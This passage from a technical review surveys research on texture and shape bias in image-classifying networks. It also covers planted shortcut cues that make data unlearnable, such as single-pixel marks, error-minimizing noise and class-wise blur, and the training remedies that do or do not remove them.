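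Ordinary networks may still use the arrangement of the patches. VGG-16 seems to use it little, since its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when Brendel and Bethge scrambled the images in a way that kept their textures. When they masked several parts of an image that were more than 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16 was roughly the sum of the effects of masking each part alone. Deeper networks combined distant parts more.

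Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested more directly whether networks use the arrangement of features. They trained a network limited to small patches, froze it, and passed its features to a second network, either in their original places or shuffled. Shuffling features instead of pixels avoids creating artificial edges in the picture. They found that convolutional networks can use relatively long-range arrangement, but how much they do depends on the images. When the patches were small, adding the second network with the features in place improved accuracy a lot on line drawings but only a little on photographs. Texture is often enough to classify a photograph, so a network has less need to learn how the parts fit together.

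### Removing one cue at a time

A network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still depend mostly on shape. Suppose, for example, that a clear shape gives a class 2 points, a clear texture gives it 3, and the network picks the class with the most points. Suppose also that shape is clear in every ordinary photograph, but texture is clear in only 30% of them. The network follows texture whenever both are clear and indicate different classes. Yet removing texture from the photographs would not reduce its accuracy, while removing shape would leave it able to recognise only 30% of them.

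*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much accuracy networks lose when one cue is suppressed. It also argues that style transfer strengthens the texture cue in cue-conflict images, because it carries over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture and covers the background as well as the object. A further criticism is that the icons people clicked on showed shapes, which may have nudged them towards shape answers. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about backgrounds. When the texture was confined to the object, shape-bias scores rose substantially across a broad range of 86 networks.

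Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 9 pieces for global shape and 36 for local shape. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results, and the people chose from written names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures:

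| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
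| CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that modern training reduces this reliance. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so training matters. However, some modern augmentation methods resemble the shuffling, which may have given the newer networks an advantage on this test. The result also varies with the type of image. Texture mattered more in networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures, and colour mattered more in those trained on medical images. Even within ImageNet, the networks relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras.

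The large drop with 36 pieces doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses shape. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all 33 by 33 patches lie entirely within one piece. With nine pieces, more than 40% do. A BagNet-33 would therefore also do far worse with 36 pieces than with nine, although it can't use the overall arrangement. The experiment counts against the idea that fine surface texture is enough, because such texture survives inside the pieces. Networks seem to need intact parts of moderate size, which usually contain both contours and texture.

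The suppression was also uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling 36 pieces left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. For the basic ResNet-50, smoothing the texture did slightly more harm than shuffling nine pieces.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fairer by matching the damage. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that didn't come from a neural network, and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories:

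$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, if altering the images reduces J from 2 to 1, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues blurred the images to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, each at many strengths. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping, which reverses the earlier ranking.

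But this doesn't directly refute Burgert and colleagues, because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as matching them. Warping bends contours but keeps them connected, so it probably preserves more local shape than shuffling. The blur weakens edges as well as texture. The damage measure is also uncertain, because its formula for separating categories used up to 512 values per picture and was fitted to only 800 pictures. A formula fitted this way can separate the clean pictures partly by chance, which would exaggerate the damage from any alteration.

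### Architecture or training

In the ICML position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks have a texture bias that more data or augmentation won't fix. Small filters favour local detail, and pooling, which combines responses from different places, discards the spatial relationships that define a shape. Kayyam argues that different training data can change a network's behaviour but not this mechanism. In the abstract, which appears under the title *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes much of the evidence for shape bias to confusing sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape.

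Given this distinction, the two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Burgert and colleagues also find that networks rely on local shape, and they don't claim that networks use the outline of a whole object. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had already concluded that networks encode short edges and the relations between them, but not how these fit together as a whole.

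Kayyam trained networks from scratch on tiny pictures of striped squares and dotted circles, at random sizes and positions. Either the shape or the texture was enough to identify the class, much as either the pixel or the object is in the marked training images. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the pictures by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

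However, the experiment gives little support to the claim about architecture. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a fully connected network, and both did better with texture alone too. The fully connected network has no small filters or pooling, so these can't be the only cause. Stripes and dots may be easier for almost any network to tell apart in a tiny picture than squares and circles. Varying the difficulty of each cue separately, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues did with predictivity and availability, would test this.

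In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) trained networks from scratch on artificial images in which shape, colour and texture could each predict the class. Some architectures couldn't learn to use shape at all. Others could, but still favoured colour or texture when these were available. Jarvers and Neumann attribute this preference to the way gradient descent combines weight updates from many images. A texture that looks similar across images should produce more consistent updates than an outline that changes with position and size.

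### The same pieces, rearranged

Doshi and colleagues devised a test in which texture can't help identify the animal. They used a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise, to make sixteen square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. At each step, the model calculated a correction for each arrangement, and the researchers combined the two. The test has 72 pairs of images made this way, covering nine kinds of animal.

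A network scores only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly, which would happen about 1.2% of the time by guessing. If it only added up evidence from inside the pieces, it would give both pictures nearly the same answer and would rarely get both right. BagNets can also detect details at the joins between pieces, which might reveal the animal, but they scored only 1.4 to 5.5%.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Both pictures correct |
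|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, so it uses arrangement to some extent. But its internal features were more alike for two different animals made of the same pieces than for two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. The later layers of EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions, showed the opposite pattern.

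The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic architecture and similar ImageNet accuracy, yet their scores differ by 54 percentage points, so training has a large effect. Details of the architecture matter too, since a ViT-B/16 trained on class labels scored up to 52.8% when it encoded the position of each patch relative to the others. Doshi and colleagues also limited which patches could exchange information in the middle layers of DINOv2. Its score collapsed when patches could use only their close neighbours, but hardly changed when they could use only more distant patches.

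A network with a high shape bias in the cue-conflict test doesn't necessarily score well on the anagram test. Training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64. Training on repainted images teaches a network to ignore texture, which is enough to raise its cue-conflict score, but recognising both animals requires combining parts across the picture.

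All the anagrams come from one diffusion model and show animals with a painted black texture, so they look unlike the networks' training photographs. Doshi and colleagues report that even low-scoring networks could recognise individual pictures, so the unfamiliar style is probably not the main difficulty. The networks ranked almost the same on a larger set of 1,440 pairs.

### People and networks

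Shape bias is 95.9% in people and 22.1% in ResNet-50, but this gap exaggerates how differently they depend on texture in normal pictures. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture, people kept 97.9% of their accuracy and several modern networks kept more than 92%. The clearest difference was on pictures cut into 36 pieces, where people did far better than the older networks. CLIP did nearly as well as people, though that doesn't show it recognised the pictures in the same way.

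Jiang and colleagues compared networks with people's brain activity instead of their answers. Using brain scans of eight people looking at photographs, they fitted a formula that predicted activity in the visual cortex from a network's features. The predictions got worse when they gave the networks blurred or warped versions of the photographs, and more so for convolutional networks than for transformers. The people had seen only the original photographs, so the comparison shows how stable the networks' features are, but not whether people's brains respond similarly to blur or warping.

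Viewing conditions also limit these comparisons. People saw each picture for 200 to 750 milliseconds, depending on the experiment, and chose from a short list of categories. With more time, they might have worked out what a shuffled picture showed. Short exposures make the task more like a single pass through a network, but they don't show everything human vision can do.

Experience is harder to equalise between people and networks. The people were naming kinds of objects they already knew, often from years of seeing them in motion and from many angles, while Kayyam's networks had seen only striped squares and dotted circles. A difference in their results could come from the visual system or from prior learning, and tests with familiar objects can't separate these. Such tests also don't show which cue a person would pick up when learning a new category. Pretraining a network on ImageNet gives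 it some experience of objects, but far less varied experience than a person has, and it didn't stop Malhotra and Bowers's networks from relying on a single pixel.

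## Training changes that remove the cue

Besides pretraining, researchers have tried covering parts of the training images, altering them adversarially and filtering them to keep a network from relying on a planted cue. Each remedy disturbs some patterns more than others, so its effect can also help show which patterns the network was using. For instance, if clean accuracy recovers when a filter removes fine detail, the network probably relied on that detail. Most remedies also make the objects harder to learn, so the results should be compared with those from clean training data.

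Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in nine ways. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent. The last column is for CIFAR-10-S, a dataset they made by adding the One-Pixel Shortcut to images that already had error-minimizing noise.

| Training | Clean data | Pixel | Noise | Both (CIFAR-10-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 | 16.67 |
| Mixup | 94.75 | 33.13 | 38.18 | 23.23 |
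| Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 25.83 | 24.38 |
| RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 51.66 | 39.62 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86 | 79.70 | 36.26 | 33.85 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 | 10.61 |
| Adversarial and Mixup | 87.90 | 10.97 | 86.71 | 13.77 |
| Adversarial and Cutout | 84.58 | 24.60 | 84.24 | 23.78 |
| Adversarial and RandAugment | 85.50 | 44.86 | 85.06 | 46.23 |

### Covering and distorting the images

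Cutout blanks out a square at a random place in each training image. For CIFAR-10, the square is usually 16 by 16 pixels. Its centre can fall anywhere in the image, so it covers a given pixel near the middle 25% of the time and one in a corner about 7% of the time. Over Wu and colleagues' 200 passes through the data, each image would appear without its marked pixel about 14 to 50 times. The network can't use the pixel in those passes, which pushes it to learn about the object. The resulting accuracy, 61.68%, is not far from the roughly 70% that Malhotra and colleagues measured when they left 10% of the training images unmarked.

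Cutout's square leaves at least three-quarters of the error-minimizing noise in place, and accuracy rose by only about six points. A blur also remains visible in the uncovered part of the picture. When Sadasivan and colleagues used Cutout on the blurred CUDA images, accuracy rose from 18.48% to 25.80%. Cutout can therefore remove a cue confined to one place, but only part of a cue spread over the whole picture.

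RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations, shifts and colour adjustments, which disturb both the position and the colour of the pixel. Combined with Cutout, it raised accuracy on the single-pixel data to 79.70%, 15 points below the result for clean data. The augmentations worked less well against the noise. RandAugment alone brought accuracy on that data to 51.66%, but adding Cutout lowered it to 36.26%, and the reason for the drop is not obvious.

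Mixup blends two training images and mixes their labels in the same proportions. The blend contains both images' cue pixels at reduced strength, and their strengths match the label proportions. This probably explains why Mixup helped much less than Cutout against the single-pixel cue.

On CUDA images, accuracy was 25.53% with Mixup, 26.93% with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, and 34.09% with AutoAugment. Sadasivan and colleagues also tried blurring the images again with random filters, but accuracy fell to 9.2% with a light blur and 13.37% with a heavier one. A second blur multiplies each frequency by another factor without cancelling the first, and it makes the training images even less like the sharp test images. Orthogonal regularisation, a penalty that pushes a layer's filters towards right angles to one another, worked better than any of these augmentations, at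 50.72%, but Sadasivan and colleagues don't explain why.

### Adding more pixels

If covering the pixel is what weakens the shortcut, marking several pixels should restore it. Wu and colleagues tested this with up to four pixels per image:

| Training | One pixel | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 33.13% | 9.99% | 9.94% | 10.02% |
| Cutout | 61.68% | 39.99% | 25.42% | 20.15% |
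| RandAugment | 71.18% | 46.45% | 34.66% | 33.51% |

A square 16 pixels wide can't cover two altered pixels that are at least 16 rows or columns apart, so the network would nearly always see at least one of them. RandAugment moves all the pixels together, and their spacing or combination of colours may still indicate the class. The extra pixels also make the alteration easier for people to notice.

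### Adversarial training

With adversarial training under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, networks trained on data containing error-minimizing noise did as well as those trained on clean data. The noise has the same limit, so the perturbations added during training can cancel it completely, and a network gains little by relying on it.

Adversarial training does not remove the pixel cue, because the change to the pixel is much too large. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured its average largest change as 0.68, so an adversarial alteration of 8/255, or 0.031, still leaves about 0.65. Accuracy with adversarial training was 11.08%, even lower than with standard training. Adversarial alterations disturb faint features of the objects, which is why they reduce accuracy on clean data. They may therefore make the pixel even more reliable by comparison. The Cutout results fit this explanation, since accuracy with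 the pixel was 61.68% with Cutout alone but only 24.60% when Cutout was combined with adversarial training.

An ℓ2 limit is better suited to the pixel, because the alteration can spend its whole allowance in one place. Wu and colleagues tested three limits:

| ℓ2 limit | Clean data | Pixel | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 94.01% | 15.56% | 19.58% |
| 0.5 | 87.68% | 43.26% | 71.00% |
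| 1 | 82.58% | 50.29% | 81.75% |
| 2 | 73.45% | 73.70% | 74.51% |

The change to the pixel has an average ℓ2 size of 1.07. A limit of 0.5 can undo about half of an average change, and a limit of 1 can undo most of it but not the larger changes. No change to a single pixel can exceed √3, or about 1.73, so a limit of 2 is enough to restore the original colour in every image. At that limit, the marked data were as useful as clean data. But the limit also lowered accuracy on clean data by more than 20 points, so it is more useful as a test of the cue than as a practical remedy.

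Size doesn't explain all of these results. Error-minimizing noise has an average ℓ2 size of 1.49, larger than the pixel's, yet a limit of 0.5 raised accuracy on that data to 71.00%. Ren and colleagues found that part of this noise's effect depends on how it combines with the image it was made for, so a small alteration may disrupt that combination without removing the noise.

The blur is larger still, with an average ℓ2 size of 6.63. None of the limits that Sadasivan and colleagues tried could undo it, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose anyway:

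| Adversarial training on CUDA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 18.48% |
| ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 44.40% |
| ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 32.85% |
| ℓ∞ limit 16/255 | 19.32% |
| ℓ2 limit 0.25 | 39.05% |
| ℓ2 limit 0.50 | 51.19% |
| ℓ2 limit 0.75 | 51.14% |

Much of the change a blur makes to an image is at the edges, but a network may identify the filter mainly from faint fine detail. A small alteration can mask that detail without restoring the edges, while larger ones probably also mask useful features of the objects. Random noise had a similar effect. Sadasivan and colleagues reached 43.85% accuracy with randomised smoothing, which trains a network on noisy images and classifies a test image by taking the most common answer over many noisy copies.

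On ImageNet-100, the ℓ∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255 gave 38.68% and 40.08%, but an ℓ2 limit of 0.75 gave only 20.58%. These images have 150,528 values instead of 3,072, so the same ℓ2 limit allows a much smaller change to each value.

### Two cues with different weaknesses

Wu and colleagues put both a pixel cue and a noise cue in CIFAR-10-S because neither remedy fully removes both. Augmentation weakens the pixel but leaves much of the noise, and adversarial training cancels only the noise, so a network trained with either remedy can still use the remaining cue.

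Combining adversarial training with RandAugment gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10-S, but this was only 46.23%, compared with 85.50% on clean data. Accuracy with the pixel alone was almost the same, at 44.86%, so the noise seems to have contributed little once both remedies were applied. The combination didn't work well because adversarial training makes augmentation less effective against the pixel. Wu and colleagues propose the dataset as a benchmark for whether a network can learn about objects despite several planted cues.

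### Removing what a linear classifier can use

Adversarial training needs no knowledge of the cue, but a remedy can also look for the cue first and then delete it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this with orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the altered images. For CIFAR-10, its weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one for each class.
2. Write W as a product QR. The ten columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and R is a 10 by 10 matrix.
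3. Remove from each image x everything that lies along the columns of Q.
4. Train the network on the resulting images.

The third step is

$$x_r = x - QQ^\top x$$

Here Qᵀx lists how far the image extends along each of the ten directions, and QQᵀx is the part of the image built from them. Because the columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles, QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Applying the classifier's weights to the new image therefore gives

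$$W^\top x_r = R^\top Q^\top(x - QQ^\top x) = R^\top(Q^\top x - Q^\top x) = 0$$

The classifier now gives every image the same scores, so it can no longer tell the classes apart.

For example, suppose an image has only three values and the classifier uses only the last one, so its direction is (0, 0, 1). Projecting out that direction turns both a marked image (0.3, 0.5, 1) and an unmarked image (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.5, 0), which removes the difference between them and leaves the other two values unchanged. In the classifiers trained on One-Pixel Shortcut images, the weights on the marked pixels stood out clearly.

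The table compares this method with adversarial training, again for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training had an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training data | No remedy | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
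| Regions-4 | 10.32% | 85.74% | 86.87% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| CIFAR-10-S | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

On the single-pixel data, accuracy after projection came within about two points of accuracy on projected clean data. The projection was designed to remove only what a linear classifier uses, so this is good evidence that the network had relied on a linear cue. The projection did not remove autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can't detect. The linear classifier trained on that data had learned weights like those learned from clean photographs, so the projection removed information about the objects instead.

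CIFAR-10-S recovered only partly, although a linear classifier can sort its images perfectly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe its noise as class-wise in one place but list the dataset as sample-wise in another. Sample-wise noise would fit the result better, since projection was also less effective on that noise alone. Ten directions capture a pattern that is fixed for each class better than one that differs from image to image.

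Subtracting each class's average image is simpler, but it failed, giving 12.62% accuracy with the pixel. The marked pixel has the same value in every image of its class, so subtraction sets it to exactly zero throughout the class, and zero marks the class as consistently as white did. The test images also can't be treated the same way, because their classes are unknown.

Projection takes little compute, but how much it lowers accuracy depends on the number of classes. On clean CIFAR-100, where it removes a hundred directions, accuracy fell from 74.14% to 26.78%. Accuracy after projection was higher, at 41.83%, when the data had class-wise error-minimizing noise, because a planted cue gives the linear classifier something else to learn and the projection then removes less of the information about the objects.

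The method also raised a vision transformer's accuracy with the pixel from 21.58% to 72.80%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't try it on CUDA. Projection would probably help much less there, because a linear classifier can make little use of a blur.

### Weakening the blur

Sadasivan and colleagues tried to undo the blur with filters learned during training. In each batch, they adjusted a separate filter for each class to raise the network's loss, then trained the network on the filtered images. With filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, clean accuracy reached 39.05%, 46.21% and 38.48%. With a lighter blur (a blur parameter of 0.1 instead of 0.3), it reached about 78%.

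They attribute the failure to the difficulty of inverting a blur without the original images or filters. But their method searches for whatever filter raises the loss, not for the inverse of the blur. Because each class has its own filter, the method may create another link between filter and class.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura got further without trying to recover the originals. They combined two steps:

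1. Sharpen each image with a slightly different random 3 by 3 filter. The centre weight averages 2.5, and the four weights beside it average −0.375 each.
2. Convert the image to spatial frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, discard the high ones, and convert it back.

The table gives clean accuracy for ResNet-18. The filtering results use the best share of frequencies for each dataset.

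| Treatment of CUDA images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25% | 17.33% | 2.68% |
| Fixed sharpening | 26.48% | 23.82% | 5.04% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% | 27.27% | 6.34% |
| Frequency filtering | 37.48% | 21.06% | 40.84% |
| Fixed sharpening and filtering | 72.60% | 50.87% | 42.58% |
| Random sharpening and filtering | 78.53% | 53.33% | 43.08% |
| Clean images, no treatment | 94.34% | 74.41% | 81.76% |

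Sharpening alone does little because it strengthens fine detail in every class by about the same factor. With the average weights, it makes the finest checkerboard pattern four times as strong relative to a flat area. If that pattern was six times as strong in one class as in another before sharpening, it still is afterwards. The random variation in the weights is too small to hide such a difference.

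Filtering removes most of the cue because it discards the frequencies at which the blurs differ most. The best combined result on CIFAR-10 came from keeping the lowest 30% of frequencies along each axis, which removes waves shorter than about seven pixels. The two blur filters in the earlier example differed sixfold in their effect on two-pixel waves but by only about 9% on eight-pixel waves.

Filtering also makes the training images much blurrier than the test images. When Kim and Sandoval-Segura kept 30% of the frequencies, even clean images gave only 46.55% accuracy. Sharpening partly compensates by strengthening the highest remaining frequencies. This probably matters more than the randomness, because filtering with fixed sharpening gave 72.60% and randomness added only about six points.

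Filtering alone did almost as well as the combination on ImageNet-100. The best setting kept only the lowest 5% of frequencies along each axis, which are waves about 40 pixels or longer. A 9 by 9 blur hardly affects such long waves, so the filter removes nearly all of the cue. The filter also removes most of the picture's detail, which may be why accuracy remained far below the 81.76% for clean images.

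The combination worked even better against the single pixel, raising accuracy from 31.05% to 87.03%. This agrees with the Gabor filter experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, where removing most frequencies also removed most of the pixel's signal. Accuracy recovered to 67.23% with autoregressive noise, but reached only 23.17% with Regions-4, whose broad tints are mainly low-frequency.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura chose the share of frequencies based on accuracy on clean test images, which would be harder for someone who had only the altered data. But the adjacent settings, 20% and 40%, also gave 73.72% and 68.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't depend on finding the exact setting.

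Other methods may remove more of the blur. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CUDA is not robust to COIN, a defence that was designed for blurred data and uses random matrix transformations.

When clean images are mixed into the training set, blur indicates the class for only some of the images, but the network may still learn little from the blurred ones. When Sadasivan and colleagues blurred 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 reached 85.61% accuracy, only slightly more than the 84.30% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. With adversarial training, accuracy was 84.34% with the blurred images and 79.41% without them, so the network learned somewhat more from them.

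### JPEG compression

JPEG compression also removes fine detail, but its effects are harder to interpret. It divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and discards frequencies within each block, using settings tuned to what people notice. Kim and Sandoval-Segura point out that compression can also remove low-frequency information, so an improvement doesn't show which frequencies carried the cue.

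Li and colleagues tested compression on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 68.22% at a quality setting of 90 to 74.46% at a setting of 10. Over the same range, accuracy with clean data fell about nine points, from 82.64% to 73.95%. The strongest compression therefore removed the noise's effect but also reduced accuracy with clean data. They didn't test One-Pixel Shortcut or CUDA.

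### Starting from a pretrained network

Most of the remedies above alter the images. Pretraining instead gives the network features of objects before it encounters the planted cue. Li and colleagues compared several unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-18 with random starting weights and on one pretrained on ImageNet:

| Training data | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
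| Robust error-minimizing noise, made to withstand adversarial training | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable noise of Ren and colleagues | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Synthetic separable noise of Yu and colleagues | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Noise from a game-theoretic generator | 13.25% | 23.17% |

Ren and colleagues' noise had almost no effect on the pretrained network, which still reached 84.10% on clean data, but noise from the game-theoretic generator remained effective. As Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on the altered data fell steadily, so the benefit depended on the pretrained weights.

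Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that the early layers matter most. They divided ResNet-18 into its four main blocks and kept some of them fixed at their pretrained values while training the rest:

| Training data | From scratch | Blocks 3 and 4 fixed | Blocks 1 and 2 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
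| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

When the early layers are kept fixed, training can't adapt them to detect the noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues argue that these layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of photographs and filter out the higher frequencies, where the noise is relatively strong. In the first two blocks, the features of clean and altered images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they differ at most in overall strength.

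However, high similarity doesn't prove the noise is gone, because later layers can amplify a small difference. Ramos and colleagues found that frozen pretrained networks retain traces of compression and sharpening too subtle for people to notice. The early layers seem to weaken some faint patterns without removing all of them.

Neither 2026 comparison includes One-Pixel Shortcut or CUDA, and earlier fine-tuning results are less encouraging. Malhotra and colleagues' pretrained networks still came to rely on the pixel, as did the ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues had first trained on clean CIFAR-10. With CUDA, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 42.42% accuracy. Perturbation size may be part of the reason, since the noise in the 2026 comparisons is faint, while the pixel and the blur make large changes that pretrained early layers can already detect. Testing all of these perturbations with the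 same pretrained network and the same fixed layers would show whether this is right.

### Noise designed for pretrained networks

Li and colleagues responded to their own finding with BAIT, a method for making noise that overrides what a pretrained network already knows. Each class has its own noise, and the method chooses it by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\, y^j)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\, y^i)\right], \quad i \neq j$$

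The right-hand part is normal training, in which a frog with frog noise is labeled "frog". The left-hand part adjusts the noise so that the network predicts "ship" for a frog with ship noise. Wu and colleagues had used transplanted perturbations to test what a trained network had learned, and BAIT optimizes the noise to succeed on a similar test. BAIT starts with wrong classes that the network easily confuses with the right one and ends with those the network treats as least similar.

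BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary error-minimizing noise generated with a pretrained network reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 59.84%, so the new objective accounts for most of the improvement. JPEG compression at quality 20 raised accuracy with BAIT to only 27.48%, but compression at quality 10 raised it to 68.08%.

Wang, Ni and colleagues instead designed noise to mislead the later layers. Their method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, compares the early features of altered images with those that a fixed reference network computes from the clean originals. It penalises differences in how strongly the features occur together, so that the noise resembles natural texture in the early layers. They report that the noise remains effective when the early layers are fixed. Noise generated simply with pretrained weights was less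 reliable. Accuracy fell as low as 28% when the trained network started from the same weights, but was at least 45% when it started from different ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed their method, DUNE, to withstand defences in general, not just pretraining. It adds faint noise to each image and shifts the overall levels of red, green and blue by amounts that depend on the class. An ensemble of pretrained networks guides both changes. As in CIFAR-10-S, a treatment that removes one cue may leave the other, since filtering out fine detail has little effect on a colour shift. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on DUNE data had lower clean accuracy, averaged over seven defences, than networks trained on any of the 12 other unlearnable datasets compared.

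## What these results show about generalisation

A network trained on One-Pixel Shortcut data classifies only about 15% of clean test images correctly. Judging by clean accuracy, Wu and colleagues write that their networks "do not generalize at all", but they also say that the network generalises well on the planted features, which the test images lack. The second description is more accurate, because a model generalises if it can apply what it learned in training to new examples of the same kind, which for these networks are marked or blurred images.

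### New images with the cue

Kim and Sandoval-Segura tested this on CIFAR-10 test images, which the networks had not seen in training. They gave each image the perturbation for its own class, the next class in the list, or a random class. The first three rows of the table show the scores three idealised networks would get, and the other rows show ResNet-18's results.

| Network | Own class's perturbation | Next class's | Random class's |
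|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the objects, with 94% accuracy | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Has only memorised its training images | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Uses only the perturbation | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Trained on One-Pixel Shortcut | 86.33% | 0.86% | 12.41% |
| Trained on CUDA | 93.17% | 6.38% | 14.88% |
| Trained on Regions-4 | 99.99% | 0.25% | 10.42% |

All three trained networks have scores close to those in the third row. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network that had only memorised its training images would perform at chance on new ones, whatever mark they had.

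The last column provides a check on the others. A randomly chosen class is correct a tenth of the time, so images with matching blurs account for about 9.3 points of the CUDA network's 14.88% accuracy. The remaining points imply about 6.2% accuracy on images with the wrong blur, close to the 6.38% for the next class. The same calculation for the pixel gives 4.2%, well above the 0.86% for the next class. How reliably the pixel overrides the picture therefore seems to depend on which two classes are combined.

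The 86.33% accuracy for matching pixels is lower than expected, since Malhotra and Bowers' networks were nearly perfect on new images with the right pixel. If Kim and Sandoval-Segura copied the perturbations from training images, many of the pixels would have been slightly the wrong colour, as in Wu and colleagues' shuffling test, which could explain the lower accuracy.

By the usual standard, some of these networks generalise better than a normal one. Sadasivan and colleagues measured near-perfect accuracy on test images with matching blurs. The rule such a network learns works on new images altered in the same way, but these differ from the images people want to classify.

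### Missing or unused features

A network may ignore an object because it never computes any features of it, or because it computes them but gives them no weight in the final decision. Suppose one feature responds to the planted pixel and another to wings, and the last layer computes its score for "plane" by multiplying the first by 10 and the second by 0. The network then fails on clean images although it can detect wings. Retraining only the last layer could fix this, but it wouldn't help if no feature responded to wings.

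Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-18. They saved the network after each pass through the altered data, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the original training set. The table gives the best clean test accuracy from any saved version.

| Data used to train the features | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
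| Adversarial noise of Fowl and colleagues | 69.99% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Regions-4 | 48.09% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 47.70% |
| Synthetic separable noise of Yu and colleagues | 43.31% |
| Error-minimizing noise, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| CIFAR-10-S | 38.98% |
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimizing noise, class-wise | 34.09% |

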